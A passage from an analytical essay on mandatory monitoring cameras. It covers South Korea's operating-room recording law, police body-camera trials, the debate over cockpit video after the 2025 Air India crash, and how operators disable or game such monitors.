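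The penalties give hospitals a further reason to avoid recording. Leaking, altering or destroying a video can bring up to five years in prison, while failing to record brings only a modest fine. A clinic that fears a damaging video therefore risks less by discouraging the request or claiming an exception than by tampering with the file afterwards. This incentive doesn't prove that clinics behave this way. The number of installed cameras doesn't show how often hospitals record, so the health ministry would need to publish how many patients asked for recordings, how many hospitals refused and on what grounds.

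The law was still in force in October 2026, when police were investigating videos from Korean medical facilities that had appeared on foreign pornography sites. *Hospital treatment, changing-room videos recirculate on overseas porn sites* (Yoon, 2026) reports that a legislator's office had found 80 such videos, 21 of them apparently from one clinic in Seoul. Much of the footage probably came from internet-connected cameras, and Yoon doesn't say that any came from the cameras the law requires. But the videos give patients as well as staff a reason to fear recording. A government that compels hospitals to film unconscious patients should also check how securely they store the video.

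### Who decides when a body camera records

Police departments often require officers to wear cameras but let them decide when to record. To see whether this discretion mattered, the criminologist Barak Ariel and his colleagues compared ten trials in 2016 that randomly assigned shifts to have body cameras or not. Officers on camera shifts were supposed to record every encounter and tell people at the start that they were being recorded, but many used their own judgement.

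At the three sites where officers followed the protocol, they used force 37% less on camera shifts than on other shifts. At three other sites, officers chose when to record during camera shifts, and they used force 71% more on those shifts than on other shifts. At the remaining four, officers ignored the protocol on both kinds of shift, and the cameras made no clear difference. On average across all ten sites, the cameras seemed to have no effect on the use of force.

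The researchers randomly assigned the cameras but not officers' discretion over when to record, so the results don't establish that compulsory recording prevents violence. Departments whose officers follow a research protocol may also be better at controlling force. Officers with discretion may switch the camera on because an encounter is already turning violent, or inflame a tense encounter by announcing that they have started to record. A direct test would randomly assign different recording rules to similar units.

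Mesa, Arizona, came closer to such a test when it loosened its recording policy partway through a year-long trial that began in 2012. Officers kept the same cameras but recorded about two-fifths less once they had more discretion. There was no comparison group, so some or all of the drop may have come from fading enthusiasm for a new device.

Even when a written rule requires officers to record, they can still choose not to if nobody checks. Some departments use sensors that start the camera automatically when an officer draws a gun. This makes it harder to forget or avoid recording a shooting, but the video can miss the argument that led to it. Officers can also comply with a recording rule by keeping the camera on but pointing it away from what matters, and a model that only counts hours of video would score this as full compliance.

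### Cockpit video after the Air India crash

Airliners must carry recorders for flight data and sound, but not for video. The NTSB recommended cockpit cameras for large passenger aircraft in 2000. Pilots' unions opposed the cameras, and the FAA didn't require them.

The argument revived after an Air India Boeing 787 crashed just after take-off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. According to the preliminary report by India's accident investigators, the switches controlling fuel to both engines moved to the cut-off position within about a second of each other. On the voice recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other said he hadn't. The report didn't identify which pilot asked the question or explain how the switches had moved.

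Willie Walsh, head of the International Air Transport Association, said video would probably have helped the investigators considerably. It might have shown whether someone moved the switches, and who, which could clear a pilot as easily as incriminate one. Supporters also pointed to a 2023 helicopter crash in Australia, where cockpit video showed that the pilot had been occupied with a phone and food.

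Pilots' unions replied that investigators already had enough data to determine the causes of most crashes, and that better data recorders would be a wiser investment. They also doubted that anyone could keep cockpit video private. Their fear gained support in the following weeks, when newspapers cited unnamed sources on what American officials thought the Air India voice recording implied about the captain. Homendy called the reports premature and speculative. A video of a pilot's last seconds would be far more tempting to leak than a transcript, and once leaked, it could stay online where his family could find it.

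Unlike most of the monitoring described here, cockpit video is mainly useful after a crash, so an airline doesn't need to watch it on ordinary days. Regulators could therefore require a camera aimed at the controls and the pilots' hands rather than their faces, and allow only accident investigators to open the recording. This would preserve much of the video's value in a case like Air India's while preventing managers from browsing it. The footage would be less useful for questions about a pilot's state of mind, and a court might still demand it.

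Voice recorders were already compulsory when the New Zealand pilots disabled theirs after a prosecution, so relying on the mandate alone is risky. A law that required video without settling who could use the footage might get cameras into every cockpit and still give pilots a reason to disable them.

### Disabling, gaming and lawful exits

Compulsion works best at keeping operators from disabling a monitor when someone else can quickly tell that it has stopped. If a locomotive camera reports its own faults, the crew has little chance of passing off tampering as an old defect. But fault reports don't show whether an engineer has moved his phone out of the camera's view.

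In South Korea, a hospital can resist monitoring legally by claiming an exception to the camera mandate, without tampering with the camera. A mandate with no exceptions would prevent this but could delay an emergency operation while staff dealt with a broken recorder. Europe's compulsory in-car cameras are not allowed to keep the video, which removes one reason to resist them, but false alerts can still annoy drivers.

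The American rail rule could eventually provide a better test of compulsion. Passenger crews work under a federal tampering ban and limits on random testing, while freight crews whose employers chose to install cameras do not. Researchers could compare how often inspectors find covered or disconnected cameras in each group before and after the passenger deadline. They would also need to count phone use, near-miss reports and accidents, because crews might stop covering the cameras but avoid being seen in some other way. Freight and passenger railroads differ in many ways, so the change within each group would be more informative than a single comparison between them.
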